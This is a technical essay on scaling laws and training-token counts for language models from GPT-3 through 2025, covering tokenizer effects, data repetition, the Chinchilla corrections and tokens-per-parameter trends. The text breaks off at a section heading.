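# Whether language models came to need more or fewer training tokens for the same capability, from GPT-3 to 2025

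## What could it mean to say that a capability needs more or fewer tokens?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Before training begins, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them, one batch of text at a time, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

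Loss is the model's average error in predicting text held back from training. The error on a token is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it one quarter. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training run takes. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) described the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

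These figures cover pretraining, the long stage in which the model only predicts text. Post-training is any later training, for instance on worked examples of how to follow instructions, and it can add capability without changing the pretraining token count.

The largest Llama 3 model was trained on 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3. But it can also do much more, so the increase doesn't show whether any given capability came to need more text. "Needs more tokens" has at least four meanings, and a capability may need more tokens in one sense but not in another.

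### Four readings of the question

The simplest reading is about how many training tokens leading models used, which is what the 52-fold figure measures. That figure reflects what developers could afford and chose to do, and it does not hold capability constant.

"More or fewer tokens" could also mean more or fewer tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the largest Llama 3 model on about 39. This ratio doesn't measure capability. It has also become ambiguous, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from Motif Technologies, describes a model with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which is about 40 per total parameter or about 950 per active parameter.

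One can instead fix a result, such as GPT-3's score on some test, and look up how many tokens later models had been trained on when they matched it. This counts the tokens used in practice, but model size can vary between the models compared. Within limits, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text, so the count goes up when developers choose to build smaller models.

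The strictest reading is about the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed capability when model size is chosen by a fixed rule. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a testbed for comparing training datasets, starts from 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier work had found this ratio close to compute-optimal, meaning close to the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute used. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* uses a more flexible rule, which is to search for the compute-optimal size separately for every pairing of a model recipe with a dataset. The two rules can disagree, since a better recipe may shift the optimum. Both keep changes in preferred model size from being mistaken for changes in how well models learn from text, so this reading comes closest to what people usually mean by data efficiency.

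An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. An older recipe produces model A, and a newer recipe produces model B, which gets exactly the same score. B is small because its developer expects many users and wants it to be cheap to run.

| | Model A, older recipe | Model B, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens used in practice | 2 trillion | 4 trillion |
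| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 200 |
| Tokens needed for the score at 20 per parameter | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |

The last entry for B is a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with the newer recipe. Training it would have taken 3 × 10²³ FLOP, against 4.8 × 10²³ for B. The developer used the extra compute to get a model that takes less compute to run. Under the fixed rule, the amount of text needed fell by half. But someone who saw only the published figures, in which the ratio rose tenfold and the token count doubled, might well conclude that models had become worse at learning from text. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a developer who builds a larger model than before will seem to need less text even if the method hasn't improved.

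### What one token is worth

All four readings count tokens, but the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. Meta changed its tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3. On a sample of English, the old one averaged 3.17 characters per token and the new one 3.94, so the same passage now makes about 20% fewer tokens. If a Llama 3 model learned exactly as much from each sentence as its predecessor, it would therefore appear to need about 20% fewer tokens. By the same conversion, 15.6 trillion Llama 3 tokens correspond to roughly 19 trillion Llama 2 tokens. That figure is rough because half of the training mix was mathematics, reasoning, code and languages other than English, which the English sample does not represent.

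How many of one tokenizer's tokens equal one of another's depends heavily on the kind of text. *Motif 3* compares tokenizers by bytes per token, where a byte is the unit of storage that holds one plain English letter. On English, Motif's tokenizer gets 5.68 bytes per token and DeepSeek-V4's gets 4.73, but on Chinese, Motif's gets only 3.51 and DeepSeek-V4's gets 4.20. Motif Technologies estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the four other tokenizers it tested.

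The tokens-per-parameter ratio also depends on the tokenizer, so a rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" is specific to a particular one. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models of a type whose average token length can be chosen freely. As token length varied, the best ratio of training text to model size stayed nearly constant when measured in bytes but shifted when measured in tokens. At 10²⁰ FLOP it was near 60 bytes per parameter. That would be 13 tokens per parameter with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averaged 4.57 bytes per token on their English text, and about 10 with SuperBPE, a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. Differences of 20 or 30% between tokenizers hardly matter beside a 52-fold rise, but they could easily outweigh a claimed saving of 10 or 20%.

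### Which tokens to count

The token count for a single training run depends on what is counted. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are tokens seen, which includes repeats. OpenAI sampled the sources it thought better more often, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered web crawl. Based on the published list of sources, training used roughly 240 billion unique tokens from a full collection of about 500 billion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on the research group Epoch AI, counts unique data points, while developers' reports often give tokens seen.

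Neither the count of tokens seen nor the count of unique tokens is right for every purpose, because a model still learns something from reading a text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated tokens as the number of fresh tokens that would have brought the same improvement, divided by the number of repeated tokens. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeats fell to one half after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. Tokens seen is therefore the better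 guide to what a model got out of its data for two or three passes, but it greatly exaggerates for dozens of passes. Uniqueness is also a matter of degree on the web. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one public collection of 24 trillion tokens that still contains many near-duplicates.

Filtering opens a wider gap between the tokens a model trains on and the raw text collected. Li and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens of web text, kept 3.8 trillion and trained their main model on 2.6 trillion. If the filter helps the model learn more from each token, fewer training tokens are needed for a given score, but the raw text may be sixty times larger than the filtered text. The relevant count is the tokens the model reads if compute is scarce, and the tokens that went into the filter if text is scarce. When text is scarce, filtering can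 even hurt. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million parameters did better on a small unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered subsets, provided they trained for long enough. The pool held only 670 million tokens, so the result is weak direct evidence about runs on trillions.

Text written by other models is the hardest to account for. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a public dataset, 1.9 trillion are a model's rewordings of existing pages. These could count as new text or as repeats in different words. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose 8.2 trillion training tokens include synthetic text from stronger open models. Through that text, the new model receives in condensed form what the stronger models learned from their own trillions of tokens, which are not included in the 8.2 trillion. In such cases, a falling token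 count may mean that part of the learning took place in another model.

### Loss and benchmarks as units of capability

Holding capability fixed requires measuring it. Researchers use either a model's loss on held-out text or its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions.

Loss is a more sensitive measure than benchmark scores. It shows small improvements in small models, which score near chance on benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). It also tracks broader ability over a large range. When *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted results on other tasks against loss, training runs of different sizes and with different ways of stretching the data fell on a single curve.

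Loss per token, however, is comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. A longer token holds more text and is harder to guess, so a model with long tokens shows a higher loss per token even if it predicts the passage as a whole equally well. The remedy is to spread the total error over bytes, which belong to the text and stay the same whatever the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

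bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

Dividing the usual loss by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from natural-logarithm units to bits. Suppose two models both achieve 0.9 bits per byte, one with 4.57 bytes per token and the other with 6.16. Their losses per token, in natural-logarithm units, are 2.85 and 3.84. Comparing those losses would make the second model look far worse, even though both models encode the text equally well.

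Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability. Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, one ordinary and one SuperBPE, came out 0.88 bits per byte apart, because merging common strings into single tokens makes ordinary text more probable before the model has learned anything. They also examined one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte on a benchmark's own text predicted the benchmark score weakly at best, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30 on four benchmarks (a strong link would be close to −1). This does not contradict the single curve, since the models were all close in ability and their scores differed by little more than the noise between runs. But a small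 difference in bits per byte across tokenizers is poor evidence of a difference in capability.

The choice of held-out text causes more trouble. A model trained mostly on encyclopedias will predict an encyclopedia well and computer code badly, so the loss on any one dataset partly measures how closely it resembles the training data. For this reason, *pretraining progress is mostly data* rejected loss as a measure for comparing models trained on different corpora. The held-out text may also have leaked into the training data. Brown and colleagues had to drop several standard loss tests because GPT-3 had been trained on the material. Even when models share training data, loss and benchmarks can rank them differently. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a model design with slightly lower training loss than its rival but worse benchmark results.

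Benchmarks are closer to what people mean by capability, but they are coarse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used 150-million-parameter models, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to one or two percentage points of average accuracy, and individual scores were too noisy to rank methods finely. It is also easy to train for a particular benchmark. When Meta added the practice questions of GSM8K to the last phase of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained 24% on that benchmark's validation questions, while the largest model barely improved. On a single test, a few well-chosen tokens can therefore replace a very large number of general ones. The choice of test can also change which corpus looks efficient. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than an older set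 of web pages in the comparison of yearly recipes and datasets, probably because the benchmarks there were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English prose. A token saving measured across different corpora could therefore change with a different set of benchmarks.

Some researchers use loss and benchmark accuracy together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* first relates training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then relates that loss to accuracy through an S-shaped curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, extrapolating from small runs across four orders of magnitude of compute only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

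## Why can the same loss be reached with very different amounts of text?

A model can finish training with a high loss because it has too few parameters or because it has read too little text. Up to a point, more of one makes up for less of the other. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, expressed this trade as a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

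Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses.

E is the loss left with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It can't be zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many different words could follow "She was born in", for example. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from limited training. The models used to fit the formula were trained on almost no repeated text, so D measures both the amount of different text and the length of training, and the formula can't separate their effects.

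*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected errors in the original constants. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, with loss in natural-logarithm units per token. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%. Halving either term takes about seven times as many parameters or tokens.

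For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.059 and the data term is 0.132, which gives a loss of about 2.01. The data term makes up more than two thirds of the avoidable loss, which is the sum of the two terms. A smaller model could therefore have reached the same loss by training on more text.

### The best split of a compute budget

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who picks N has also picked D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives

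L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls, but the data term rises because the budget now pays for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, 1% more of either lowers the loss by the same amount. For GPT-3, 1% more parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.00021, while 1% more tokens would have lowered it by about 0.00048, more than twice as much for the same extra compute.

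Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

With the corrected constants, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.513 and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.487, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both. The best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 53 billion parameters on about 990 billion tokens, or 19 tokens per parameter.

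The exponent a matters most for large models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale if a is 0.5, but if a is higher, this ratio falls as compute grows, and the largest models should be trained on very little text for their size.

### The case for large models and little text

When OpenAI designed GPT-3, the best available estimate of a was 0.73, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). By that paper's rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

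Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a much larger model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually have settled. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

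Brown and colleagues cited this analysis as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter version on 23, and the largest on 1.7. Under the 2020 rule, taken literally, GPT-3's compute would have gone into an even larger model, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size.

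Other developers used even fewer tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their rule must eventually fail, because the training text grows so slowly with compute that the predicted loss drops below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. They estimated that this would happen near 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though they thought the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

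### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the split again with larger models. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, then estimated the exponent in three ways.

One method used whole training curves. The team trained each model size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. This gave a = 0.50.

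In another method, the team set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and for each one trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. They then fitted a parabola to the final losses at each budget to estimate the model size with the lowest loss. These sizes gave a = 0.49. The same method gave 0.50 on a different web collection and 0.53 on computer code.

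Fitting the formula to all the final losses gave a = 0.46. This is close to the other two estimates, but the difference grows with scale. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the training curves implied 3.7 trillion tokens and the formula 12 trillion. Even the lower figure is 12 times the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on.

To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile. The corrected formula predicts losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in scores.

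Some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from two other changes. It used a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and stored the parameters more precisely during training. These changes lowered the loss in small-scale tests. A smaller experiment avoids most of this problem. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, about the size their own rule recommended, and one with 4.7 billion, about the size the 2020 rule recommended. Both used the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

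### Why the two rules disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 for the same quantity that Hoffmann and colleagues measured as 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down, so their losses were higher than necessary.

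Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and several others in more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They then corrected one suspected fault after another. Their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, were:

| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
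|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer's compute included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues found 0.88 in their raw data and reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.717.

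The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the compute used in a training run by about 10% for the larger models and up to 90% for the smallest, so small models looked more compute-efficient than they were.

Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In 2020 it lasted 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. That could be longer than a small model's entire ideal training run, so the model needed extra text to finish warmup. The batch size was also a problem for small models, because at half a million tokens per batch, the smallest runs allowed only a few hundred weight updates.

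All these faults were worst in the smallest runs, where they pushed the apparent best ratio of tokens to parameters into the hundreds or above a thousand. At the largest budgets tested, the ratio was around ten. Because the 2020 rule overestimated how much text small models needed, the line through those points sloped steeply downward and gave far too little text for models at GPT-3's scale.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had offered, moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and training tokens. With everything else tuned, Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.497 without any decay. When extended to Chinchilla's compute, their rule gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

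Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how the two groups had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This makes little difference for a model of GPT-3's size, but in a model with 20 million parameters the table can be half the total. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the 2020 study's size range and counted only non-embedding parameters, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

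The simulation applies the formula to models with as few as 790 parameters, far below the tens of millions in the Chinchilla study's smallest model, so its close match with 0.73 may be partly luck. But Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two accounts differ on how much each cause mattered, and only Porian and colleagues identified the warmup problem. Both conclude that the 2020 exponent resulted from the counting method and the small scale of the experiments, and that the true value is close to 0.5. The change from GPT-3 to Chinchilla therefore came from measuring the best split between model size and training text differently, and had little to do with how much a model learned from its text.

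### How solid is "about 20 tokens per parameter"?

The Chinchilla study's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, yet the team trained the model on 20 per parameter, in line with the study's other two methods. The study also reported a strangely narrow range for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

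The original losses weren't public, so they were recovered from a figure in the paper. Each point's position gave a model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. Refitting the formula to 240 recovered runs exposed two faults. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

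The corrected fit gives a = 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, and a best ratio of around 20. All three original methods then agree. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second, independent reading of the same figure that puts the exponent at about 0.50, with a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the one first published.

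Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the original data. The published parameter counts didn't match the published model designs, in some cases by up to 15%. They refitted the formula with three different versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. It fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

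They then deliberately altered the parameter counts to see what kinds of error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number shifts the best ratio of tokens to parameters but leaves it constant across scales. Adding the same number to every count changes small models proportionally more than large ones, so the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Leaving out embedding parameters has much the same effect, which fits Pearce and Song's explanation of the 2020 result.

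These checks all reuse one laboratory's training runs, so they show that the ratio holds despite bookkeeping errors, but not that it applies to every dataset and model design. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better text lowered the best ratio. The developers of the MiniCPM models found a higher ratio and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues doubted that explanation because their own models had most of the same improvements, yet the best ratio was still close to Chinchilla's.

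### Eight ways to reach GPT-3's predicted loss

The formula can also run in reverse. For a target loss and a chosen model size, the tokens needed are

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The table applies this to a loss of 2.0085, using the corrected constants. The formula predicts this loss for a model with GPT-3's size and token count, trained with Chinchilla's data and methods. It isn't GPT-3's measured loss, since OpenAI used different text and a different tokenizer.

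| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large | unlimited | 109 billion | 0 | unlimited |
| Very large | 1 trillion | 181 billion | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Twice the optimal size | 82 billion | 446 billion | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| Compute-optimal | 41 billion | 777 billion | 19 | 0.61 |
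| Half the optimal size | 21 billion | 2.0 trillion | 95 | 0.77 |
| Overtrained | 13 billion | 5.7 trillion | 439 | 1.4 |
| Smallest possible | 6 billion | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Compared with GPT-3's balance of model size and training text, the compute-optimal balance reaches the same loss with 39% less compute but 2.6 times as many tokens. Chinchilla's correction therefore saved compute by training smaller models on more text. It did not change how much a model of a given size learns from a given text.

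The compute saving is larger for models that were further from the best split. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3, 2.0 for Gopher and 3.0 for Megatron-Turing NLG. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the saving at two to four times for the largest models of their day, depending on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also treats the move to Chinchilla's split as an improvement whose value depends on compute.

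Near the compute-optimal model size, developers can use much more or much less text to reach the same loss with little extra compute. A model twice the optimal size needs 43% fewer tokens but 15% more compute, and one half the optimal size needs 2.5 times as many tokens and 26% more compute. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar with their own formula, in which models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20% more compute. Developers are therefore fairly free to choose a model's size for other reasons, such as the cost of running it.

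The overtrained row is the least certain in the table. A 13-billion-parameter model would need 5.7 trillion tokens with the corrected constants, but 1.4 trillion with the constants as first published, or 1.8 trillion with those constants before rounding. The estimate varies this much because the model's small size accounts for most of the allowed loss. The target exceeds E by 0.191, and the size term takes up 0.146 of that, leaving 0.045 for the data term. An error of 0.01 in the size term, in either direction, would change the estimate to 3.3 or 11 trillion tokens. Claims about how much text a small model needs to match a large one are subject to this uncertainty.

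The limit at the other end is steadier. However large the model, the formula requires at least 109 billion tokens, about a seventh of the compute-optimal amount. This ratio is the same at every target loss, because it depends only on the two exponents:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 7.1

The original constants would give 8.5, so the faulty fit matters much less here than for the overtrained model. GPT-3 had already achieved a good part of this saving, since it trained on 300 billion tokens and the compute-optimal number was 2.6 times that. Increasing its size to a trillion parameters would have cut the tokens by only another 40% and required 3.4 times the compute.

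No one can test an infinitely large model, and even GPT-3 is more than ten times larger than any model used in the fit. Adding separate terms for size and data may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares this sum with a formula that combines the two more as the 2020 paper does. On one set of runs, that formula had about a third of the sum's error when extrapolating to larger models, but it was barely more accurate on the most distant predictions.

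The 2020 paper's joint formula implies that an infinitely large model would need about 130 billion tokens to match GPT-3, not far from 109 billion. This is only a rough check, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models that could reread their text. If the limit is even roughly right, no increase in model size could cut the text needed to a tenth of the compute-optimal amount. A saving that large would require better text or a better way of learning from it.

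## Why were models after 2022 trained on far more text per parameter?

Hoffmann and colleagues gave developers a target of about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule, and for about a year the largest models stayed near or below it. Meta trained LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, on 22 tokens per parameter. But it trained Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, on 286 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, on about 1,875, which is more than ninety times the Chinchilla target.

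Around the same time, many developers switched from dense models to mixture-of-experts models, which complicates the parameter count. Layers in such a model contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and uses eight per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for any one token.

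The table gives both ratios. Most of the figures come from an Epoch AI list of models. The sizes of the DeepSeek-V4 models come from DeepSeek's model card, and their token counts come from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
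| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | all | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | all | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | all | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | 38.5 |
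| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 73 billion | all | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 1,180 | 10,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 40 | 950 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
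| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 49-fold spread in that family's tokens-per-parameter ratios comes almost entirely from differences in model size. The largest sparse models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were trained on 15 to 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, but on 400 to 670 per active parameter. Active parameters determine the compute spent on each token, while total parameters are a better guide to how much the model can store. The two smaller sparse models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, whether one counts total or active parameters.

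### How fast did the ratio grow?

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025. Recent models had reached about 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Epoch lists 37 models, from Chinchilla in March 2022 to EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, and gives a ratio for 33 of them. All except Chinchilla have downloadable weights.

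A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those 33 ratios, by release date, reproduces the 3.1-fold figure. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 2.0 to 4.7, because models released in the same month often differ tenfold. It is probably still too narrow, since the models aren't independent. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, both appear with 15 trillion tokens. Changing the sample or the way of counting gives these growth rates:

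| Models in the fit | Growth per year, active parameters | Growth per year, total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 3.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| The 28 released since 2023 | 3.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| The 27 dense models | 3.4-fold | 3.4-fold |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters also rose among dense models, so counting only active parameters doesn't fully explain the trend. But the choice between counting active and total parameters matters a great deal for the period since 2023, because sparse models make up a larger share of later releases.

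In the same list, token counts rose almost fourfold a year, while active parameters rose by only about a quarter. If developers had followed Chinchilla's rule with the same growth in compute, both would have grown about 2.2-fold a year. Instead, they used nearly all the additional compute for more text rather than larger models.

The growth rate also depends on which models are sampled. This sample includes Llama 2 7B but not Llama 3 8B or any Qwen3 model. It also mixes flagships with models meant for a single graphics card, so a single growth rate hides the difference between them. In Meta's releases, the largest model of each generation went from 22 to 29 to 38.5 tokens per parameter, an increase of about 1.5-fold a year. Among its models with 65 to 70 billion parameters, the ratio rose from 22 to 214 in 14 months.

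The list ends in July 2025, so later releases can serve as a rough check on the growth rate. The last two models on the list, Kimi K2 and EXAONE 4.0, had 484 and 438 tokens per active parameter. Another year of 3.1-fold growth would have brought the typical ratio to about 1,400. Of the three 2026 models in the first table, two are below that and one is above.

Developers of closed models rarely publish sizes or token counts. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred sizes from the speed and price of the companies' services. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, though he thought his figure could easily be off by a factor of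 two. The estimates suggest that closed models followed a similar course, but their ratio of tokens to parameters can't be calculated without token counts.

### The best ratio is not always 20

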